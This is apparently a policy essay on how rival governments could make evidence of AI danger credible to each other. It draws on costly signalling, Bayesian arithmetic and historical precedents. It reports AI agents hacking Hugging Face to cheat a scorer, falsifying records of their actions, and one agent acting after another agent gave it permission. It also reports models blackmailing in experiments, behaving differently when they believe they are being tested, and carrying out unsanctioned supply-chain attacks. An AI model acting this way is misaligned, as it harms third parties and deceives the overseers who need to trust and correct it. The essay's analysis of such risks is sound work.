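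The test shows what the models can do with their safeguards off, which is what a foreign intelligence service would want to know, because it would not plan around the public version. A sceptic could correctly object that the institute had switched off those safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error had given the models a head start. A member of the public therefore could not simply point the released model at a company and get in.

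Capability tests are risky to show to a rival. They are the clearest evidence of how fast AI's attack skill is growing, and a military reader may treat them as a specification for what to build. The institute's comparisons also indicate how long a follower would have to wait for similar capabilities. In 2026 it found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

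The American response to Mythos shows what one government did with evidence of power. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, observed that the White House gave up its hands-off approach and began, in effect, to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models. Britain's cyber security agency responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. These precautions are sensible, but they don't slow the development of the next model.

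Capability tests are more promising when the feared attacker is a criminal. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Hendrix that the United States and China could seriously harm each other by hacking long before these models existed. Webster thinks AI adds a danger from third parties who previously lacked the skill. Neither government wants criminals to have Mythos-level tools, so the December results could support an agreement about which models developers may release for anyone to download.

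### Laboratory experiments on behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when told to. Other experiments test whether models misbehave without being told to. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in one such experiment, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In July the institute had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking skill.

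Experiments of this kind have an advantage over incidents because testers can compare two models in the same situation, repeat the trial many times, and change one condition to see whether the behaviour changes. The Hugging Face attack happened once, and OpenAI has since locked away the model that drove most of it.

The usual objection is that researchers build the settings to produce bad behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, is the best-known target. The researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where a model would learn that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options and acknowledged that real situations would seldom be so stark, so an official could fairly say that the experiment is a weak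 guide to how models will behave in real use.

Artificial settings can also make models look safer than they are. In a variant of the same experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of trials where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of trials where it stated that it was being tested. A model's stated beliefs are weak evidence of what drives its behaviour, but a gap that large is a reason not to assume that laboratory rates are always too high.

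Part of the objection no longer holds. During the institute's own testing, Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack against real targets that GPT-6 Astra had carried out in simulation. This shows that the behaviour isn't limited to simulations. But because the two models came from different companies, it doesn't prove that the simulation predicts how often GPT-6 Astra would attack real targets. The Hugging Face attack also began in an artificial setting, with tasks that could not be solved, and it targeted a real company.

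Senders should be careful with the word "deception". The agents in the Hugging Face case worked hard to falsify records of their actions, and at least a fifth of those studied showed an interest in doing so. But in a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An American official who told Beijing that the agents had plotted against their makers would be exaggerating, and a Chinese expert with the translated report could quickly point that out.

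### Expert judgement

None of these tests or incidents establishes how likely a catastrophe is, so governments have to rely on judgement for that. Toner wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like the Hugging Face attack and that even the leading experts had not worked out how to prevent one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal opinion, the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

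In 2023 the heads of the leading American AI companies and several prominent Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such a declaration shows that people in more than one country are concerned, but it contains no probability estimate or specific request.

Surveys provide numerical estimates of the danger, but these may not help the sender's case. Later in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at about 5%. A government that used 5% as p in the two-government example would keep racing unless it also considered extinction far worse than the catastrophe in that example.

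Expert forecasts have a poor record. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date in a similar survey the year before. Any sceptic will notice that opinion that can move so far in a year is a weak basis for a treaty. However, the error here was to expect progress to be too slow, which should not reassure a government that hopes to deal with the danger later.

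Specialists have also misjudged evidence available to them. Nguyen recalled that many people in cybersecurity dismissed Mythos as hype or marketing, then hurried to check and found that its abilities were real. Nguyen had expected an autonomous attack like the one on Hugging Face but thought it would come from criminals, not a leading American laboratory.

An official might add that many of these experts work for AI companies, sell AI security or campaign for regulation. Assessments that scientists from many countries write together, such as the International AI Safety Report, are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Dated predictions would also help. A written forecast from 2025 that agents would soon attack third parties to cheat on a test would impress a sceptic more than a later claim that everyone had seen it coming.

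### One incident, two readings

The Hugging Face attack can serve as evidence of power or of lost control, depending on which facts the sender puts first. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents divided work, handed projects to one another and reached goals that similar agents would probably not have reached alone. Over several days, they broke into a technology company without human direction. A commander of military hackers might read this and ask how to obtain such a force.

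The same reports contain facts that would trouble that commander, because agents that behave this way are a liability to whoever owns them. The agents attacked their owner's systems as well as Hugging Face's. They spent days on a problem that didn't exist. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on once another agent, rather than a person, had given permission.

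OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the underlying cause was misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended. A government that briefed its rival in the first week would have described the attack as hacking, but by September it could have presented the same attack as a failure to control AI models.

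Observers have drawn other lessons from the incident. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the attack after American models refused to process the data. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, took this as a reason not to judge models by their country of origin, and some Chinese commentators took it as proof that Chinese models are better. Neither lesson has much to do with restraint, and a sender who does not say what the incident shows may find that the recipient adopts one of them.

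A sender can't show loss of control without also showing some capability, because nobody fears a weak system that ignores its instructions. The sender can show enough capability to make the danger credible and spend the rest of the briefing on what the owner failed to foresee or stop. Even then, an ambitious official may reply that better engineers would keep the capability and remove the fault. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement gives this reply some support, but the official would be relying on the same safeguards to hold for much stronger models, and nobody knows whether they would.

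### What to look for in the evidence

The most important quality of the evidence is its relevance to the recipient's interests. If the Center for American Progress is right that the Chinese Communist Party fears disorder above all, Beijing will care less about damage to an American start-up than about out-of-control AI agents in Chinese banks or power grids. Nguyen suggested weaknesses in the global financial system as common ground, since both economies depend on it. A Chinese delegation trying to persuade Washington would need different material. American officials already worry about criminals using open-weight models, so evidence of such misuse would interest them. However, it would also encourage them to demand limits on the open releases that China promotes.

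Evidence is stronger if the recipient can reproduce it without trusting the sender. Chinese officials cannot rerun the Hugging Face attack or the December tests on OpenAI's models, but they could run a published behavioural experiment on a Chinese model in a Chinese laboratory. British and American government testers have already evaluated one leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the best American closed models at hacking. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of the July agents soon. Once they do, Chinese officials will be able to test whether their own companies' systems behave the same way. If the systems do, officials could no longer dismiss the problem as American carelessness.

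The leaders who decide are rarely specialists, so the evidence also has to be clear. "An AI under test broke into another company to cheat" needs almost no explanation, whereas a 73% success rate on expert exercises means little to someone who doesn't know the exercises. Evidence that is easy to explain tends to be hard for others to reproduce, so a sender can pair a clear incident with an experiment showing that it can happen again.

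Finally, the evidence has to support the restraint the sender wants. The Zero Energy results justify stronger network defences and limits on who may use a model, but someone who fully accepts them could still oppose slowing development. The Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so it is a good argument for rules on testing inside companies and for prompt incident reports. Toner noted that no existing American policy would have required anyone to disclose the attack.

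To argue for pacing, a government needs evidence that control is falling behind as models improve. Two findings suggest this. GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks in simulation than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common over the course of one training run. OpenAI treated the problem as a reason to slow down and paused some training after the incident. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold. But one comparison between models and one training run are weak grounds for asking a rival to hold back a national programme. The case would be much stronger if the same trend appeared across several generations of models from both countries, but nobody has yet published evidence of this.

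## Making the evidence believable to a rival government

A rival can dismiss even well-chosen evidence if it distrusts the sender's motives. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. If both countries stopped now, that gap would remain, so when an American official warns that AI is too dangerous to keep developing, a Chinese official may reasonably wonder whether Washington is frightened or just wants to keep its lead. Washington would have similar doubts about a Chinese warning, because China would gain time to catch up if the United States slowed down.

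Evidence from a government that wants a slowdown can be unreliable even if the government doesn't lie, because it will tend to look harder for alarming results, show the worst of them and describe them in strong terms. Rivals are suspicious of its companies too. ChinaTalk reports that in August 2026 a commentary channel of Chinese state television described Anthropic as a tool of Washington's AI arms race.

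### How much suspicion weakens a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is high, with a 50% probability of catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is low, with a 2% probability. The recipient's overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%, well below the thresholds for restraint in the two-government example.

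The rival now presents an alarming report. The recipient thinks such a report would appear 90% of the time if the danger were high, but also 60% of the time if it were low, because the rival gains by alarming the recipient. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be high in 100, with reports in 90 of them, and low in 900, with reports in 540. So the danger would be high in only 90 of the 630 cases with a report, or 14%.

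Suppose instead that the recipient can run the test itself, and thinks the test would raise a false alarm in only 5% of low-danger cases. Then 45 of the 900 low-danger cases would produce an alarming result, along with 90 high-danger cases, so the recipient's estimate of the chance of high danger would rise to 90 out of 135, or 67%.

| What the recipient learns | Chance of this if danger is high | Chance of this if danger is low | Belief in high danger | Estimated probability of catastrophe |
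|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 10% | 0.068 |
| The rival's report is alarming | 90% | 60% | 14% | 0.089 |
| Its own test is alarming | 90% | 5% | 67% | 0.34 |
| Its own test finds nothing | 10% | 95% | 1% | 0.026 |

Only an alarming result from the recipient's own test raises its estimate of the probability that the danger is high past 1/6, where mutual restraint becomes stable, and past 1/4, where a government would stop even if its rival kept racing. A more dramatic report from the sender would hardly help. If the report were certain to appear when the danger was high, the estimate would rise to 16% instead of 14%. To reach 1/6, the evidence has to be about four times as likely to appear when the danger is high as when it is low.

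Repeating the warning does little good either, because reports from one government are not independent. If it had a motive to exaggerate the first, it might have exaggerated them all for the same reason. By contrast, four independent reports of the weak kind would together raise belief to 36%, enough to pass the lower threshold.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on how likely the recipient thought high danger was beforehand. A government that started at 1% would reach only 15% after its own alarming test, and would keep racing.

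### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be informative when both sides want the same outcome, because neither has a reason to mislead the other. It is much less useful between rivals. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) explains that people struggle to convey private information credibly when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

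In the two-government example, a government could gain a lot by lying about AI. Suppose the sender knows that the danger is low, at p = 0.02. If both governments race, it gets about 33. If it frightens its rival into stopping and keeps racing, it gets 94, so the lie gains it about 61. Now suppose the sender knows that the danger is high, at p = 0.5. If its rival races, the best it can do is stop alone, for an average of −100. If it persuades the rival to stop as well, it gets 50, a gain of 150. A warning would therefore be believable if sending it lowered the sender's payoff by between 61 and 150, because an honest government would accept that loss and a bluffing one would not.

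A costly signal is an action that a sender would be unlikely to take if its message were false. Political scientists distinguish sunk costs, which the sender bears whatever happens next, from tied hands, where the sender incurs a cost only if it goes back on its word. A government would sink costs by making a company scrap a nearly finished model. It would tie its hands by writing a limit on training into law, because breaking the limit would mean a public fight to repeal it. Quek adds costs that a sender commits to now and bears in instalments. A long pause in training is an example, since the sender gives up more of its lead each month.

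A costly signal reveals what the sender believes, but that belief may be wrong. If the United States halted a large training run, Chinese officials could conclude that their American counterparts were sincerely worried but had misread their own data. The signal would still be valuable in an assurance problem, where a government needs to know whether its rival will hold back.

### How officials and citizens respond in experiments

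These models assume that a recipient recognises a costly signal and updates its beliefs sensibly. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested part of this assumption in a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how the politicians, and the public, judged a country's resolve. But resolve means willingness to stand firm in a dispute. A government that wants restraint on AI has to convince a rival that it will hold back, which may be harder.

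*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on reassurance. The participants were members of the American public, and the experiments used the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. People who distrusted Iran tended to discount the signal, so a gesture that required sacrifice pushed opinions further apart. If Chinese officials behave the same way, an American pause in AI development would mainly impress those who already favour working with Washington. The size of the effect may differ among officials, because the respondents were ordinary citizens with no intelligence reports and no responsibility for the outcome. Still, hardliners often have a say in whether a government accepts an agreement,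 and the experiments suggest they are the hardest to reach.

A larger study of officials gives more encouraging results. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with local governments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over policy. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each could then give up tickets in a lottery to win a trip to the United States in order to see the findings of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the findings moved their estimates part of the way towards them, and further when the study was larger. They showed little sign of favouring results that confirmed their existing views, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

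The second experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors from a group of 1,818 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

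A briefing on AI can't be expected to have the same effect. The letters were cheap, and a mayor who sent them did not have to worry about what other towns were doing. The mayors also heard the evidence from a municipal association they trusted, and Hjort and colleagues left open how mayors would have treated a less credible source. The experiments make it plausible that leaders will listen to evidence and act on it, but only under conditions that rival governments would have to create.

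Politicians are also less open-minded about subjects on which they already have strong views. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures about public services. The politicians' attitudes distorted their reading, and did so more when the researchers gave them more evidence. More evidence may therefore fail to persuade a minister who already regards AI safety as an American trick.

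### Powell's evidence on Iraq

The best-known modern attempt to persuade other governments with secret evidence took place at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, spent more than an hour arguing that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played recordings of intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs of supposed weapons sites, and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax could cause panic. He told the council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made.

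Some of the sources were very weak. Powell showed drawings of mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, based largely on the account of an Iraqi defector in Germany code-named Curveball. German officials doubted him, and the CIA did not question him in person until 2004. He later admitted making the story up. Powell also said that most American experts thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. He acknowledged a dispute, but left out that the dissenters included specialists at the US Department of Energy, who were among the government's leading experts on the subject.

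Many Americans found the presentation convincing, and *The Washington Post* titled its editorial the next day "Irrefutable". France, Russia and China were not convinced and asked for more time for the UN inspectors already in Iraq. In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the council that the tubes were unlikely to be for enrichment. The United States and its allies invaded without a new resolution, and their own search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

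As in the survey experiments on the Iran deal, the evidence worked best on those already inclined to trust the sender. Washington was gathering an invasion force near Iraq, so other governments had reason to think it would have made much the same speech even if the weapons didn't exist. In the terms of the Bayesian example, they rightly assumed a high chance of a false alarm.

Colin Powell's 2003 speech to the UN about Iraqi weapons makes American warnings about AI harder to believe today, and Chinese officials can cite it to dismiss them. A government sharing evidence can avoid some of the speech's faults by including the views of its own dissenters, stating how many separate sources support a claim, and saying which claims it could not check. Iraq also shows the value of inspectors who answer to neither side. The UN inspectors' findings were closer to the truth than Powell's, although they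 had less access to secret intelligence than the American government.

### Outside investigators

A government can ask outside investigators with less at stake to examine and report on an AI incident. In the Bayesian example, suppose the recipient thinks these investigators would raise a false alarm 30% of the time instead of 60%. Its belief in high danger would rise to 25% and its estimate of the probability of catastrophe to 0.14, just short of the lower threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the estimate would reach 0.18 and pass the threshold. Investigators therefore have to be convincingly independent to make a difference.

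The August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably not meet this standard in Beijing. It was much more credible than a statement from OpenAI alone, but both outside groups were American, both specialise in AI risk, and OpenAI controlled what they could see. A Chinese official could accept every fact in the report and still suspect that the case was unrepresentative. Two changes would help: including an investigator nominated by the recipient, or by a third country that both sides trust, and giving investigators the right to publish without the company's approval.

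Commercial rivals could also test each other's models, since a company gains by exposing a competitor's faults. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests could reveal problems that a company would rather overlook in its own product. But they would reassure Washington more than Beijing, because two American companies that compete for customers could still both benefit if China slows down.

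### Tests the recipient can repeat

The sender has to supply the instructions given to the model, the software around it, the number of trials and the rule for scoring them so that the recipient can repeat the experiment. The recipient should then be free to change these details, in case the sender has chosen a setting that makes any model look bad.

An offer to share a test is a sign that the sender trusts its own evidence, because the offer could backfire. If the recipient ran the test and found nothing, its estimate of the chance of high danger would fall from 10% to about 1%, leaving the sender worse off than if it had kept quiet. A government that doubted its evidence would be reluctant to take that risk.

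But an AI model may behave well because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models had become more likely to tell test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose this makes a test miss a real danger half the time. A clean result would lower the recipient's belief only to 6%, while an alarming one would still raise it to 53%, enough to pass both thresholds. So the two governments should agree before testing that a clean result does not prove safety. Otherwise a rival that wants to keep racing can run the test once, find nothing and claim that the model is safe.

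### Joint assessment and the test ban

In a joint assessment, experts from rival governments study the evidence together and sign a single set of findings. Each side can question the other's data, and neither can easily dismiss conclusions that its own scientists have signed. The best-documented precedent is the Conference of Experts, which met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would cheat, and the three governments had not agreed on whether other countries could detect a secret test. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle this before diplomats negotiated a treaty, and Khrushchev accepted. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent experts to Geneva, as did the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. James Fisk of Bell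 Laboratories led the Americans, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation.

After seven weeks they agreed on a detection system with about 170 posts on land and ten on ships. The posts would detect sound waves, radio signals and tremors, while aircraft collected radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because their tremors resemble those of earthquakes. The experts thought the system could identify most underground explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each year, between 20 and 100 earthquakes would still look suspicious, and inspectors could visit those sites.

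The agreement led Eisenhower to offer, the day after the conference ended, to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year while talks went on. Negotiations began on 31 October, and from November the three powers observed an informal moratorium for almost three years.

But the experts had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single explosion, a US test in Nevada in 1957. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the Americans set off several more. The tremors were weaker than the experts had expected, so the proposed system would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. American officials presented the new data in January 1959. The Soviet delegation suspected that Washington was using its own unverified measurements to escape an agreement it had just signed, and for most of the year it refused to reopen the question. Meanwhile an American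 physicist, Albert Latter, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion a hundredfold or more by setting it off in a large cavern.

Scientists from both sides met again in Geneva in November 1959 and failed to agree. Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided Soviet experts". The dispute then narrowed to how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations from outside the other's borders. It did not ban underground tests, which both superpowers continued for nearly three decades.

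The Geneva case is only a partial guide to a joint assessment of AI, because the experts were studying how to detect tests and did not have to persuade anyone that testing was dangerous. It still shows that scientists from hostile governments can agree on a technical question and that their agreement can bring leaders to negotiate, but also that such an agreement is fragile when the evidence is thin and one side controls the next batch of data. The experts had no agreed procedure for revising their findings. An AI assessment would need one from the start, because new models appear every few weeks and most of the data belongs to a few companies. The two governments could agree in advance that either may submit new results, that the other may inspect the raw data, and that the same panel will meet at fixed intervals to consider the results.

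They would also have to choose what to study. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need to tell users how AI systems work. This suggests that the two countries share enough vocabulary to begin. But the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before AI agents became common, and include a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Official documents also reveal little about which risks a government would make sacrifices to avoid.

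Governments have some institutions to build on. At a UN summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models, according to Tanner and colleagues. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories recommended bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks, with help from US national laboratories such as their own. Either proposal could produce shared methods, but neither commits the two governments to examining the same evidence and signing the same conclusions.

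### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to a joint assessment of the dangers of advanced AI. Governments including the United States and China asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD commented on drafts.

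China nominated a panel member for the second edition of the assessment. The United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to support the second and nominated no one. American scientists and companies still took part. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese AI developer. Two of the senior advisers, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Either government would find it hard to claim that outsiders wrote the whole assessment, but both can say they never agreed to its conclusions.

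The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Under the UK government's procedures, published in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the writers should explain where experts disagree and can record dissenting views. This is an advantage over Powell's speech, because a sceptical reader can see where the evidence is weak. According to the UK government's list of members, panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, so Beijing can hear them from someone it chose.

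The report has two limitations as evidence for a rival government that better membership would not fix. It summarises existing research, much of it from American and British laboratories, so it offers no independent measurements to a reader who distrusts those laboratories. It also goes out of date quickly. The second edition appeared two months before Mythos and five months before the Hugging Face attack. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt bad policies, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

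A newer UN panel has wider membership. Its 40 experts include two from the United States and two from China, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China supported scientific advice but wanted the panel to focus on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, so a sceptic could object that the two assessments are less independent than they appear.

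Despite these problems, an international panel may reach people whom an American company cannot. In July 2026 China's official news agency, Xinhua, covered the panel's first report respectfully. Its article, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), reports Bengio's warning that scientists cannot rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, whether people misuse it or it acts on its own. Chinese state television treated similar warnings from Anthropic very differently a few weeks later, though one article from an English-language service is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

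### Restraining one's own companies first

A government that limits its own developers before asking its rival to do the same gives up something a bluffing government would want to keep. In the two-government example, stopping first also makes a lie less harmful to the recipient. A government tricked into stopping while its rival races gets almost nothing, but if both have stopped and the danger turns out to be low, each gets 50, compared with 33 in a mutual race. The recipient can therefore accept the risk that the evidence is wrong, provided it can check that the sender has stopped.

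By this measure the United States has sent a weak signal. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the arrangement is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies went further in public commitments that September, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. But a company can drop a promise when a competitor pulls ahead. OpenAI sent a more convincing signal when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, because this delayed a valuable project, although Beijing could see it as a delay for ordinary repairs.

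The size of a sacrifice also depends on which country makes it. A country that is two years ahead gives up little by pausing for six months, so China might learn little from such a pause. China would give up a lot by holding back an open-weight model because it promotes open releases abroad, so Washington might take that step seriously.

Self-restraint can be limited and conditional. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty. The Americans gave up little by making this promise, since they had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before and could continue testing underground. The promise was also not the only reason for the treaty, because the Soviet Union had already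 agreed to host talks in Moscow. But other countries could detect an atmospheric test within days, so Khrushchev did not have to trust Kennedy to keep his promise.

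## Deciding what to disclose and what to withhold

The more of a warning a rival can check, the more the sender has to reveal. A full account of an AI accident might include an unfixed software flaw, the tests that exposed the model's behaviour, or the training methods that made the model so capable. If spies learned of the accident, the account might also reveal how they did so. Without such details, though, a suspicious government can dismiss the warning as a mere assertion. Political scientists call this conflict between persuading others and protecting secrets a disclosure dilemma.

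### Why governments keep evidence to themselves

The main theory comes from the American political scientists Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They considered a government that knows another has broken an international rule. Revealing the violation brings "incrimination benefits", such as pressure on the culprit to stop. It also brings "adaptation costs", the harm done when others change their behaviour in response to what they learn. A government faces a dilemma only if both are large. If the culprit already knows about the spy satellite that collected the evidence, or can't afford to hide from it, the government loses little by revealing the violation.

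In 1962 the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba and won wide support. The following March, an official complained in a CIA memo that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 American officials found that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons programme. They kept the evidence private, although they recognised that publishing it would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan.

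Governments can try "scrubbing", or releasing a conclusion without the sensitive details. Carnegie and Carson found that this often fails because others can't check or act on a bare conclusion, and they suspect manipulation if the sender has a stake in the outcome. Withholding details can also look like guilt. In a dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to reveal its shipyards' input costs, saying that competitors would benefit. The European Union could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its firms or hiding a breach. An AI company that withholds its logs as trade secrets would raise the same suspicion.

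Carnegie and Carson's solution, in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), is for a government to give the details to a few vetted officials at an international organisation. The officials store the details securely, judge whether they support the government's claim, and publish only their conclusions. The organisation needs secure systems and a reputation for impartial technical work. Carnegie and Carson tested the idea on every known case of nuclear proliferation. As the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency's inspectors also gained stronger powers in the 1990s, so better protection of intelligence probably does not explain the whole fall. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judged that sharing intelligence is risky for both spy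 agencies and inspectors, but critical to checking arms control agreements.

A vault can be useful even if some countries break into it. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber-espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but the arrangement still kept the details from everyone else. That protection would help less with AI, because the United States and China are among the countries most able to break in, and each is the competitor the other most wants to keep out. Governments can also choose what they submit, so the United States could report every Chinese accident but few of its own.

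In the nuclear cases, a government accusing Pakistan wanted to convince third countries, whereas a government describing an American AI accident to Beijing would be giving the details to the rival best placed to exploit them. A panel from neutral countries would protect those details better than a team that included Chinese specialists, but Beijing would find the panel's findings less convincing.

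The two-government example shows how a sender might weigh these options. At p = 0.2, mutual restraint is worth 50 to each government and a mutual race is worth −32, so each gains 82 if both switch from racing to restraint. The table uses assumed, illustrative figures for how much each form of disclosure would raise the chance of that switch and how much the sender would lose from what its rival learned.

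| What the sender discloses | Rise in the chance of mutual restraint | Expected gain | Cost of what the rival learns | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 percentage points | 24.6 | 30 | −5.4 |
| Conclusions only | 5 points | 4.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Details to a joint technical team | 20 points | 16.4 | 6 | 10.4 |

With these numbers, full disclosure is worse than silence, and the joint team is the best choice. But if the team leaked so much that the loss rose above 13.3, the sender would do better to release only its conclusions.

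### The Soviet warning about South Africa

On 30 July 1977 a Soviet satellite found a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. A second satellite made four more passes on 6 August, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Jimmy Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop South Africa from becoming a nuclear power.

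Washington had no evidence of its own. In a draft reply dated 10 August, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (Christopher, 1977), the acting Secretary of State asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout so that the Americans could form "an independent judgment". The coordinates would have helped them aim their satellites. He also objected that Moscow had issued a press statement at the same time as its private warning.

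Within three days American officials had enough information to think that the Soviet claim was probably right. They wanted help from France, South Africa's main nuclear supplier, so they too had to decide how much to disclose. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (Farley, 1977), the State Department proposed sending the French foreign minister a letter with the general conclusion. The American ambassador would receive the sensitive details separately, to use with the French as he saw fit. The department also suggested bringing Canada or the IAEA into any inspection, since neither had a commercial interest that would make its findings suspect.

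A government can reveal what it is able to detect even when it leaves its sources out of a warning. Brezhnev's message did not mention how Moscow had found the site, but an American intelligence official concluded from it that Soviet satellite photography had improved, according to *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper report from that August.

Under pressure from abroad, South Africa covered the test shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site. Its first test, planned for that month, would not have caused a nuclear explosion, because the device had a core of depleted uranium. The real test was due in 1978, so the warning came early enough to prevent it but did not end the weapons programme. In *Information Items* (Brzezinski, 1977), Carter's national security adviser passed on the State Department's prediction that South Africa would drop or delay the test and might stockpile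 weapons in secret.
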